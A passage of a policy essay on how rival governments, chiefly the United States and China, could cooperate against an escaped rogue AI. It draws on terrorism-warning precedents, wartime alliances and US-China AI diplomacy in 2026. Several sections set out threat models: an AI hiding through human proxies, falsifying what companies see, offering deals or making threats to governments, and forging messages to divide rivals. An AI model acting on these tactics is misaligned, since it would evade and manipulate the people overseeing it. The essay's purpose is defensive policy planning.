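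This duty applied even to Iran, with which the United States has no diplomatic relations. On 3 January 2024, two Islamic State suicide bombers killed more than 80 people in Kerman, at a ceremony for Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom an American drone had killed exactly four years earlier. A week before the attack, American officials had privately told Iran of a terrorist threat inside its borders, according to CBS News. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that the warning was specific and timely. Iranian state media, citing unnamed sources, later denied that it had arrived. According to the Iran Times (2024), the state media suggested that even if it had, the United States would only have been trying to protect itself from Iran's response.

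Two months later, the CIA's Moscow station told Russian officials that ISIS-K, a branch of the Islamic State, was planning an attack. The next day, 7 March, the American embassy issued a public alert advising people to avoid crowds, especially at concerts, for 48 hours. The alert did not name the group, according to The New York Times' *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). On 19 March Putin told the FSB's leaders that such statements resembled "outright blackmail" and aimed to destabilise Russian society. Three days later, gunmen killed at least 143 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow.

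Russia had its own evidence of the danger. Faulconbridge (2024) reported in *U.S. embassy warns of imminent attack in Moscow by 'extremists'* that hours before the embassy's alert, the FSB announced it had stopped an ISIS-K cell from attacking a synagogue. But in the same speech, Putin told the FSB that its most important work was the war in Ukraine and the hunt for pro-Ukrainian saboteurs, according to The Moscow Times (2024).

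Distrust may not be the whole explanation. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported that Russia's state news agency had called the American information too general to use. Alexander Gabuev, in a Carnegie Endowment discussion, cited press reports that the warning had mentioned both ISIS-K and Crocus City Hall. Even with a venue and a group's name, the FSB still had to find the suspects, whereas the 2017 tip had enabled police to find particular people. The 48 hours also passed without an attack, which would have made the warning look false to anyone already inclined to doubt it.

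Putin kept blaming Ukraine after the attack, although the Islamic State had claimed responsibility and published a video. On 25 March he conceded that radical Islamists had carried out the attack, but asked who had ordered it. Crikey, an Australian news site, reported that Russia's ambassador in Washington blamed the United States for the lack of cooperation on terrorism, while Americans said Russia had never taken much interest in it.

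### A rogue AI as the third party

The United States warned Iran and Russia in 2024 because it could do so without trusting or negotiating with either government, and could choose how much to reveal. A government that found a rogue AI on servers in a third country could warn its rival just as easily. It would also have a stronger motive, because the bombers in Kerman didn't threaten Americans, while an AI spreading through Chinese networks could soon reach American ones.

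Sources on a rogue AI could be much harder to protect, however. Intelligence on terrorists often comes from the terrorists' own phones and meetings. The best evidence that a rogue AI was inside China might come from American spies who had broken into Chinese networks, and a useful warning would show Beijing where to look for them. American officials might pass the warning through a security company or a friendly government to hide where it came from. That would take time, and Chinese officials might give less weight to a report that did not come from Washington.

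A rival that receives a warning must also decide whether to act on it, and how sure it needs to be depends on what acting would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a concert hall would do 1,000 units of harm, and that extra guards would halve the harm at a cost of 5 units. The guards are worth posting if the chance that the warning is true is above 1%, so a government should post them even if it thinks the warning is almost certainly a trick. Now suppose a rogue AI would do the same harm, and that disconnecting a region's data centres would halve it at a cost of 300 units. The government should then act only if it is more than 60% sure. Putin was unwilling to treat an American warning as sincere even when the necessary precautions were fairly cheap, so a warning that calls for a shutdown is likely to meet much more resistance.

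Brezhnev's tip succeeded because the Americans could check it with their own satellites instead of taking it on trust, and the shaft in the desert could not be moved. Chinese engineers could likewise check an American warning on their own networks, but an AI might have moved or changed its methods before they finished. They would then find nothing, as Russia did during the 48 hours, and might conclude that the warning had been false. The sender would need to keep answering questions during the search, which Russia failed to do after its tip about Tsarnaev. A permanent warning line would help if the officials at each end were allowed to answer.

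Rival governments ought to find it easier to agree that a rogue AI is an enemy than to agree on who is a terrorist. Akhmadov found asylum because some Americans sympathised with Chechen independence, but few people would sympathise with an AI that threatens everyone. Neither government could have the AI as an ally, as Russia had the Northern Alliance, unless one of them tried to capture it.

Governments could still apply the label "rogue AI" too broadly. Beijing might use it for an American program that helps Chinese citizens get around censorship, and Washington might use it for a Chinese open-weight model that criminals had modified. The two governments already disagree about which AI dangers are real. If they adopted a rule as quickly as the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, and left its terms as poorly defined, each could later demand help against systems that the other considered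 harmless. A narrow test, such as whether the developer has tried and failed to stop the system, would prevent much of this.

A narrow definition would not stop a government from blaming an enemy it already had in mind. The Islamic State repeatedly claimed responsibility for the Crocus City Hall attack, and Putin still implicated Ukraine. A rogue AI might claim nothing, or claim to be working for someone else. Leaders who had told their people for years that a rival country was the main danger would find it awkward to announce that the rival was innocent this time.

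Cooperation against al-Qaeda and the Taliban was closest in the first few months, and the United States kept its base in Uzbekistan for four years. Goodwill that faded at the same rate would last long enough if governments could contain a rogue AI within weeks, but it might not if they had to search for dormant copies for years. By then each government would have other uses for its engineers, and the one that had suffered less would probably lose interest first.

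## Shutting down a rogue AI across borders, and its power to divide governments

A government that learns a rogue AI is on its territory has to get the machines switched off, but it owns very few of the computers there. Suppose one copy runs in a data centre near Frankfurt. An American cloud company owns the servers, and somebody with a Brazilian address has used a stolen credit card to rent them. The company can close the account within minutes. If the AI has broken into the company's control software, closing the account may do nothing, and someone in the building will have to pull cables or cut the power. German network operators could block the building's traffic in the meantime. If the companies refused, German officials would need legal grounds to order these steps.

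### Who would have to act

Companies would carry out most of the shutdown. Cloud firms know who rents their servers and, after identifying one suspicious customer, can look for others who behave similarly. Data-centre owners control electricity and physical access, and network operators can isolate a building or a region. Governments can order all of them to act, promise to cover their losses and pass on lists of infected machines. Only governments can search their own military and intelligence computers. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers prepare quick and flexible containment measures, and that developers, government departments and the state institutes that test AI models coordinate better across borders.

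The United States and China can both act well beyond their own territory through their companies. An American firm could switch off its servers in Ireland without waiting for a treaty, and a Chinese firm could do the same in Malaysia. Washington could get those Malaysian servers switched off much more easily if Beijing helped.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes an agreement on AI development in which each country regulates its own companies and the others check that it does. Most of the machines that run AI are easy to find. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. In an emergency, officials could use such a list to decide where to look first, but it would leave out the small sites where an AI might prefer to hide.

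Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, describes other ways an AI could hide in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. It could recruit people to rent servers and buy property for it, so that its headquarters legally belonged to humans. It could also falsify the information a company sees, so that copies of the AI working for themselves appeared to be doing their normal jobs, and the company might then honestly tell officials that nothing was wrong.

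One uncooperative state could keep the AI going. Suppose every other country removed its copies, but 1% of the original number survived in the state that refused. If the number of copies doubled every day once the other countries reconnected their networks, it would return to its original level within a week. A government might refuse without having any sympathy for the AI, because it wanted to see evidence first or suspected that a request to switch off its best data centres was a trick to hold back its AI industry.

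If Washington and Beijing agreed, they could put heavy pressure on a small country and, as a last resort, destroy its data centres. Neither could safely do that to the other. Even a small country might become hard to coerce if the AI had time to establish itself there. Cold Takes suggests that an AI headquarters could acquire enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate before attacking it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

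### Acting without a rival's consent

Since consent might come too late or never, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The RAND paper assumes the AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres.

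| Measure | Could the United States do it alone? | Harm to other countries | What a rival might take it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Yes, with enough suitable warheads | Damage to power grids, communications and computers | A pre-emptive nuclear strike |
| Global internet shutdown | Only in part | Disruption of finance, public safety, traffic control and industry | Preparation for war |
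| Specialised AI sent against the rogue one | Perhaps, if someone can build it | Overloaded computers, and a second AI that might escape control | A cyberattack |

Vermeer gives the warning about a nuclear strike. The other two entries in the last column are inferences from what the measures involve.

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics, but the pulse is strong only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering a land mass the size of the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may weaken it more than most. Nobody can know how well the attack would work without trying it. The explosions might do more damage to the electricity grid than to the AI's chips, and the people fighting the AI would need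 electricity too. Other nuclear powers might retaliate before anyone could explain the explosions. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

Shutting down the internet sounds milder, but no single switch can do it. Vox, which interviewed Vermeer about the paper, explains that stopping a widely copied AI might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Twelve organisations run the root servers, which are at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington might persuade all of them to stop. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

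The big networks that carry traffic around the world matter more, and most are probably based outside the United States. There are also over 1,000 exchange points where networks connect and several hundred undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Some of the busiest exchange points are in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, so Washington would need help from the governments there or would have to attack facilities on their soil. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise the search for its copies without the internet.

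The third measure is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would multiply on infected computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, although nobody has built one. A hunter could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But the hunter's builders would have to restrict it to keep it under control, and the restrictions might leave it too weak to win. An American hunter would also have to break into a Chinese computer to clean it. Chinese engineers might be unable to tell it from the rogue AI, and if China released its own hunter, the two hunters could attack each other.

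Vermeer looked for measures that needed nobody's consent and found none that was reliable. He recommends planning with partners before a crisis, so that many countries could take quick local action at the same time, with less damage. If that is right, the United States needs China's help even against an AI that started in California.

### An enemy that can make offers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the risks of advanced AI, thinks a rogue AI would offer governments something in return for leaving it alone. Fighting smallpox would have been harder if the virus could have made Moscow such an offer. Shulman explains how a rogue AI would do this in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

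An escaped AI could contact governments that have fallen behind in AI (Shulman's examples are North Korea, China and Russia). It would ask for servers and for workers to build robots, and offer advanced technology in return, some of which the government could test straight away. It could point out that if the government refused, another country might accept. It could also threaten to release a biological weapon or kill particular leaders. Shulman thinks distrust between the great powers makes such deals more likely. If they are too suspicious of each other to take precautions together, those that are behind will badly want help catching up.

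The best Chinese models are now close behind the American ones, so a leading American model would be less valuable to Beijing than Shulman's example suggests. Access to American military networks would be worth much more, and the AI could offer Washington access to Chinese ones.

Karnofsky also imagines vaguer promises. An AI might tell people that it will probably end up in charge and will treat them better if they help it now.

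Shulman's main precedent is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés had a small force, and most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec empire were its local enemies, who later came under Spanish rule themselves. Patel adds that the British East India Company allied with some Indian kingdoms against others and ended up ruling them all. These alliances were less foolish than they look now. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades, and they kept some privileges under Spain. They also had little idea what would follow, whereas modern governments have heard warnings about rogue AI for years.

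An AI might divide two governments without making a deal with either. For example, it could let American spies find forged messages in which Chinese officials promise it servers. In the payoff example with a threat of 100, a state should act only if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to act. Suppose the state starts out 80% sure that its rival will act, then finds three apparently independent signs that the rival has made a deal with the AI and will hold back. If each sign is twice as likely when the rival will hold back as when it will act, the state's confidence drops to exactly one third, and it should no longer act.

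Or the AI could let a military laboratory capture one copy, which would offer to work there while the other copies kept running elsewhere. The laboratory's government would then have a reason to delay the shutdown and to hide why it was delaying.

### Could any government trust such an offer?

Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, and hoped that even China and Russia would refuse. But Patel also thought the AI could get around a refusal by posing as a criminal gang that wanted to rent a server farm.

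In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, gives a more general reason to doubt an AI's promises. He applies a standard theory of war, in which two sides bargain over resources and fight if they can't find terms that both will keep. An AI that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will soon be able to demand better ones.

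Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a government and an AI are dividing resources that yield 100 a year, and that fighting would reduce the yield to 80. If the government has a 70% chance of winning now, it can expect 56 a year from fighting, so an offer of 60 looks attractive. A year later its chance of winning has fallen to 20%, it can expect only 16 from fighting, and the AI cuts the government's share to about that amount. The government gets about 76 over the two years by making the deal, compared with the 112 it could have expected from fighting at the start.

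Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, and adds a result about rivals. If an AI needs something that it can get from any of several identical groups, each group ends up no better off than it would be without a deal. A coalition that controls the supply can ask for much more. For instance, if safe servers are worth 100 to the AI and cost a government 10 to provide, the United States and China together could hold out for nearly 100. If they compete to supply the servers, each will undercut the other until the price is close to 10. Real governments are not identical, and the United States could ask for more because it has most of the chips. In Mohseni's model, even a coalition loses this leverage once the AI can do without people, unless people can still threaten the AI with serious harm.

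These arguments show that a separate deal would probably turn out badly, but not that every government would refuse one. In the payoff example, a state whose rival is already acting against a threat of 100 gains only 20 by joining in. Suppose the AI offers that state something worth 200. The state does better by accepting if it thinks the AI is more than 10% likely to deliver. If the threat were 200, it would need to think the AI was more than 35% likely to deliver. A government that thinks the AI is a liar may still see a 10% chance, especially if it believes its rival is also listening to offers.

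The AI also might not be able to trust a government. The government could take the AI's technology and then cut its power, so a weak AI might have to hand over the technology first. That would make its offers more dangerous, since leaders who think they can cheat an AI have less reason to refuse it.

### Wars against an enemy that could bargain

The Second World War tested whether allies who distrusted each other would resist such offers. In August 1939 British and French officers were in Moscow trying to arrange an alliance against Germany. They had come by slow merchant ship, and the leader of the British team, Admiral Reginald Drax, arrived without written authority to negotiate. They could not promise that Poland would let Soviet troops cross its territory to fight the Germans. Hitler could offer Stalin eastern Poland and freedom to act as he wished in Finland, Estonia and Latvia. His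 foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, landed in Moscow on 23 August and signed a pact with the Soviet Union that night.

Stalin did not need to trust Hitler, who had written in *Mein Kampf* that Germany should take land from Russia, to make a pact with him in 1939. Stalin gained territory within weeks and hoped for several years of peace. The peace lasted 22 months, during which Germany conquered France and bought Soviet grain and oil. In June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Winston Churchill and others had warned Stalin, but he suspected that the British wanted to drag him into their war.

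A government might make a deal with a rogue AI for the same reasons Stalin made one with Germany, if the AI offered something immediately while the coalition against it offered slow talks and a large share of the danger. Delaying a confrontation could harm that government more than it harmed Stalin, because an AI might grow stronger much faster than Germany did.

In the Declaration by United Nations of January 1942, 26 Allied governments pledged not to make a separate armistice or peace with their enemies. The pledge covered only countries that each government was already at war with, because the Soviet Union was neutral towards Japan. A year later President Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. In October 1943 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China declared that they would fight until their enemies surrendered unconditionally, and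 that those fighting the same enemy would handle its surrender together.

The promises came under strain near the end of the war. In March 1945 American intelligence officers in Switzerland met Karl Wolff, an SS general, to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy. The Western Allies told Moscow about the contacts but would not let Soviet officers attend. On 3 April Stalin accused them of promising Germany easier terms if it let their armies advance east. Roosevelt angrily denied it. Later that month Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, offered through a Swedish intermediary to surrender to the Western Allies while continuing to fight the Soviet Union. President Truman and Churchill refused and told Stalin about the offer.

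The alliance survived, but in some ways this was an easy case. Hitler had broken so many agreements that few people would have accepted another, and by 1945 Germany had little left to offer. Historians still debate whether Stalin approved contacts with German agents in Stockholm in 1943, when Germany was much stronger. A rogue AI would probably make its best offers early, before it had betrayed anyone.

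The Chinese Nationalists and Communists did much worse against Japan. They had been fighting a civil war and formally became allies in 1937, after Japan's full-scale invasion. Japan won over the second-ranking Nationalist, Wang Jingwei, who left the wartime capital in December 1938 and from 1940 led a Japanese-backed government in Nanjing. In January 1941 Nationalist troops surrounded about 9,000 soldiers of the Communist New Fourth Army and killed or captured most of them. Neither party made a separate peace with Japan, but each saved part of its strength for fighting the other. The Nationalists kept large forces around the main Communist base, and full civil war resumed in 1946.

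Washington and Beijing could behave the same way even if neither ever answered a message from the AI. Each might keep its best engineers guarding military networks against the other and spare only a few to hunt for copies of the AI. Wang's defection suggests another danger, which is that an AI might need to win over only a cloud company, a general or a provincial governor with a large data centre, rather than a president.

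### A pledge against separate deals

The wartime cases and general research on commitments give some idea of what a pledge against separate deals with a rogue AI would need, though the details here are inference. The pledge would have to cover more than formal agreements with the AI, because a government could break its spirit by keeping a captured copy, accepting stolen secrets or leaving a few infected machines alone. It should also apply to companies and armed forces, which an AI might approach first.

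The most useful promise the governments could make to each other would probably be to report every approach from the AI within hours, as Truman and Churchill reported Himmler's. If each government regularly told the other what the AI was offering, a forged message about a secret deal would be less convincing. Officials could not always know that they were dealing with an AI, so the promise would also have to cover approaches from suspicious human intermediaries.

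No government would want to be the first to give up the chance of a deal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes commitments that take effect only when enough others have joined. Some American states, for example, have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have signed up. A pledge on rogue AI could take effect once the United States, China and enough other countries to cover, say, 90% of the world's AI computing power had joined. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States could reassure others about its use of powerful AI, also suggests that a joint agreement might allow stronger commitments than a promise made alone.

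The pledge would need a penalty. Suppose a secret deal with the AI is worth 30 to a government and the penalty for being caught is 50. The government will be tempted to cheat unless it thinks the chance of being caught is above 60%, and inspectors are unlikely to be that good. The penalty might also be small during an emergency, because the other side would still need the cheat's help to shut the AI down. It would be easier to make the deal less valuable. If members had to share or jointly destroy whatever an AI gave them, a government could not expect to keep an advantage over its rival for long. If this cut the value of a deal to 5, any chance of being caught above 10% would be enough to deter it.

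*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* goes further and proposes that the American and Chinese governments each hold a switch that could shut down the other country's leading AI laboratories, with an international agency checking the arrangement. Each government could then act if it thought the other was sheltering a rogue AI. But each could also use its switch in any other dispute, and the AI might steal a switch or imitate its signal. The switches also would not shut down copies outside the laboratories. Governments would more likely agree that each could watch the other shut down particular data centres.

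Stalin's choice in 1939 suggests that a pledge should also include help. Poorer countries would be more likely to refuse an AI's offer if the great powers had already promised them engineers, spare computing power for hospitals and banks, and compensation for machines they switched off. North Korea might still sign and cheat, so the other members would need a plan to isolate it.

Governments should make the pledge early, because an AI that already has something to offer can try to stop them from agreeing. Mohseni similarly argues that people should settle an AI's future terms while they can still halt its development, since later they would be bargaining with something stronger.

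Banning all talks with the AI would be a mistake, because negotiators might learn where its copies are or keep it occupied while engineers prepare a shutdown. The Western Allies had good reason to talk to Wolff, whose contacts with them led to the surrender of German forces in Italy in early May 1945. But Stalin's accusation would have been harder to believe if Soviet officers had been in the room. For the same reason, American officials who talk to a rogue AI would be wise to let Chinese officials listen.

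## Suspicion and agreement between the United States and China on AI

Letting Chinese officials listen to talks with a rogue AI would go well beyond anything Washington has promised Beijing. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep people involved in some military decisions. They had not publicly agreed to slow AI development, inspect each other's work or help each other in an emergency. They were quarrelling over chips, copied models and free model downloads, and any of these disputes could delay a joint response to an escaped AI.

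### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | To hold the first government talks on AI risks | The talks lapsed |
| Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | No published way to check |
| Busan, October 2025 | To keep working together on AI | No government talks on AI for almost a year |
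| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a new government dialogue | A first session in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | To continue the dialogue and open an incident channel | A promise to talk again in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, according to Bessent | Another leaders' meeting due in December |

The statement on nuclear weapons is still the clearest of these, because it concerns one decision and makes humans responsible for it. Most of the others are promises to keep talking. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from Tsinghua University, takes Busan as a sign that Republicans as well as Democrats see a need to deal with China on AI.

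Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought the Beijing summit had made discussion of AI more pragmatic. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was less impressed. Its *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the new Board of Trade seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out AI, advanced chips and export controls.

The first session of the new dialogue nevertheless took place within the trade talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the session, and *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) lists the dialogue alongside tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. Trade officials at least meet regularly, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks, and either side could withhold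 cooperation on AI to get a better deal on something else.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the brief text that came out of Xi's visit to Washington, lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel together as the seventh of eight items. The two sides were to "exchange views" on AI's risks and benefits, and again in November.

It is unclear whether the United States and China held the AI dialogue planned for November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. A week later EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the session. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, still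 described the session as set for that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place. Officials may have met without saying so, or they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the session.

That conversation, on 19 November, lasted about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Most of what is known about its outcome on AI comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day. Lawder and Chiacu quote him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. These promises differ, because a drone that chose its own targets in a war that a general had ordered would break the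 first but not the third.

The two presidents meant to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Chip controls

The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own.

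Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the November rules would test the improvement in relations.

On 16 November, Washington restricted Chinese access to a certain kind of data centre for its own reasons. Suppose that the next day American officials had warned Beijing that an escaped AI was running in data centres of that kind in Malaysia, and had asked Chinese companies to stop using them at once. Chinese officials would have had good reason to ask for proof before complying, and the AI could have used the delay to copy itself elsewhere.

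The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide some of their AI chips. If about a third of China's AI chips are smuggled, as Epoch AI estimates, a full list of the machines that a rogue AI might be using would also reveal export violations. A company might leave some machines off the list, and then nobody would search them. Washington could promise not to punish anyone for what a company reveals in an emergency, but it would be better to make that promise beforehand.

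The two countries would also find it hard to agree on a fair way to divide the losses from a shutdown. The United States has about 72% of recently installed AI computing power, and China has about 10%. If each country switched off machines equal to 5% of the world total, the United States would lose about 7% of its capacity and China would lose half. If each switched off a fifth of its own machines, the United States would give up seven times as much computing power as China. Either government could sincerely object to one of these rules as unfair.

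Spying allegations involving a Chinese national and Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia, added to the suspicion in November. China called the allegations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised. Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the allegations. But accusations of spying at Los Alamos ended exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in 1999, and an American official who remembered that would hesitate to let Chinese engineers into an American data centre, even to look for copies of an AI.

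### Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation means training an AI model to imitate a strong model's answers to a very large number of questions. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, and companies often do it with their own models. American officials object to Chinese companies distilling American models without permission. According to the Center for American Progress, the White House publicly made this accusation after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026.

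The dispute could hinder safety work, because testing a model, like copying it, involves sending it many questions. If an American model escaped, Chinese engineers might want to send tens of thousands of questions to an ordinary copy of it to learn how it behaves and what it is likely to try. The company that made the model could not easily distinguish this testing from an attempt to copy it. The company might block the engineers when they most needed access, or let them continue and later find that a Chinese competitor's model had improved.

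Distillation could also confuse investigators. A model trained on another's answers tends to pick up its phrasing and habits, so a rogue Chinese model might look American. And if an American model went rogue, some American investigators who knew that Chinese companies had copied it would suspect a Chinese copy first.

During Shenzhen week, Bessent described "dangerous" Chinese open-weight models that attackers were already using, and said that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. But anyone can download these models, so finding one in an attack on American hospitals would not show that Beijing was involved.

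Washington might respond to such an attack by asking Beijing to stop Chinese companies from publishing stronger models. Chinese officials would notice that this also protected American companies, most of which sell access to private models. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. His company had used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, so a halt in publishing could also deprive defenders of a tool they use.

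So far, American restrictions have fallen on American models. The Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but had not done so by September, after American technology companies objected. It kept two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* says that the administration wanted both models disabled worldwide because of a hacking incident linked to China. A Chinese official who thinks American safety rules are a disguised trade weapon would have expected restrictions on Chinese models instead. But the administration has kept the rules behind these decisions secret, which makes it hard to cite the decisions as evidence of good faith.

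The episode also shows that a promise to withdraw dangerous models would affect the two countries differently. An American company can switch off a model that runs only on servers it controls, but Beijing could keep such a promise for open-weight models only by preventing their release.

### Genuine threats and ordinary competition

Around the start of September, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many people took as a list of China's conditions for the coming talks. The first was to separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition. The second was that the United States should show that any rules applied equally to its own companies. The post also proposed joint testing, and possibly regulation, of AI abilities that could cause serious harm.

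The Center for American Progress thinks the first condition is a sensible place to start and that the United States already meets most of the second. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models. The assessment of the second condition seems generous, because the audits do not begin until January 2028 and it was unclear whether the federal government was investigating OpenAI.

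Separating threats from competition is hard because each government can gain by reclassifying one as the other. The entries below are inferences from what officials on each side have said and done.

| Case | Likely American view | Likely Chinese view |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that its developer cannot stop | Threat | Threat |
| Terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon | Threat | Threat |
| A Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking abilities | Threat | Mostly competition |
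| Distillation of American models | Threat | Competition |
| Chinese access to advanced chips | Threat | Competition |
| An American AI agent spreading political messages in China | Nuisance | Threat |

The governments agree on the first two cases, one of which is a rogue AI. But in the first days of a crisis, nobody would know which case it was. An escaped AI that used a Chinese model to break into American networks would look to Americans like the third case, and one that wrote political messages to reach Chinese users would look to Beijing like the last case.

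Each side also suspects the other of using safety as an excuse. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, and they expected it to tighten its controls on China. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures should not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. American officials, in turn, worry that China would welcome a rule that held back the leader while Chinese companies caught up.

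These suspicions would do the most harm when one government asked the other to stop something. For example, one might ask the other to halt the training of a new model because an escaped AI may have tampered with it. This could delay the receiver's work by months, and a dishonest rival would make the same request.

"Loss of control" also has no clear shared meaning between the two countries. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that Chinese sources define it in many ways, and the Tsinghua essays use it in at least two. Sun Chenghao lists loss of control over advanced AI among technical risks, alongside chatbots' false statements. Qi Haotian, who writes about the armed forces, worries about a battle moving too fast for its commanders and turning a small incident into a war. Neither use is quite the same as an AI copying itself to new machines to avoid shutdown.

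An American official who told Beijing that a company had "lost control" of a model might therefore alarm the wrong people or nobody. It would be safer to describe what had happened, for example that a model was running on machines its developer could not reach. In July, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the talks to begin by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", but Xinhua's list of results contains no such definition.

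### Why self-interest might still be enough

The Chinese Communist Party's main aim is to stay in power, and the Center for American Progress points out that a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten that. Self-interest alone therefore gives party leaders a reason to want to know how American companies prevent escapes. At the launch of the new organisation, Xi said that AI should always be under human control. Some experts took this as a hint that China might restrict its own open-weight models if they became dangerous.

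The same interest could also make Beijing harder to work with. A party that cares above all about its authority will not want to admit that an AI has escaped from a Chinese laboratory, or let foreigners search the computers it uses to watch its own citizens. It may fear that the United States is offering help as a pretext for interfering.

Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that the United States should reassure Beijing that it will not use AI to undermine the Chinese Communist Party's rule. Otherwise, they warn, Chinese leaders might neglect safety, rush to build enormous data centres or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. The reassurance would be especially useful if an American AI escaped and began stirring up unrest in China, because Beijing would have less reason to think Washington had planned it.

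Their argument from American self-interest begins with chip controls, which they thought had slowed China but could only delay its development of very powerful AI. If so, the United States will have to live with Chinese systems that could escape, so it has a direct interest in how well Chinese companies control them. They also expected Trump to be better placed to make a deal than many people assumed, because he cares more about shared interests than shared values and no longer insists on a liberal international order.

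This has proved partly right. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and put AI on the agenda, which few would have predicted during the trade war of April 2025, when Brundage and Werner were writing. But Trump has shown more interest in deals on tariffs and farm goods than in the kind of AI agreement they proposed, with commitments each side could check.

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, gives a reason to cooperate that applies equally to both countries. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may increasingly mistake a technical failure for an attack. Neither country gains from a war that starts this way, whoever is ahead in AI. This is probably the strongest argument for cooperation between the two governments, because even one that considers a rogue AI science fiction can want a quick way to explain an accident to the other.

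### Unofficial talks between experts

Unofficial meetings laid much of the groundwork for the official talks. Diplomats call such meetings "Track 2", and talks between governments "Track 1". In Track 2 meetings, scholars, former officials and retired officers can discuss an awkward idea without committing anyone to it. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019. They have also produced three reports on terminology, because the two sides kept using the same words differently.

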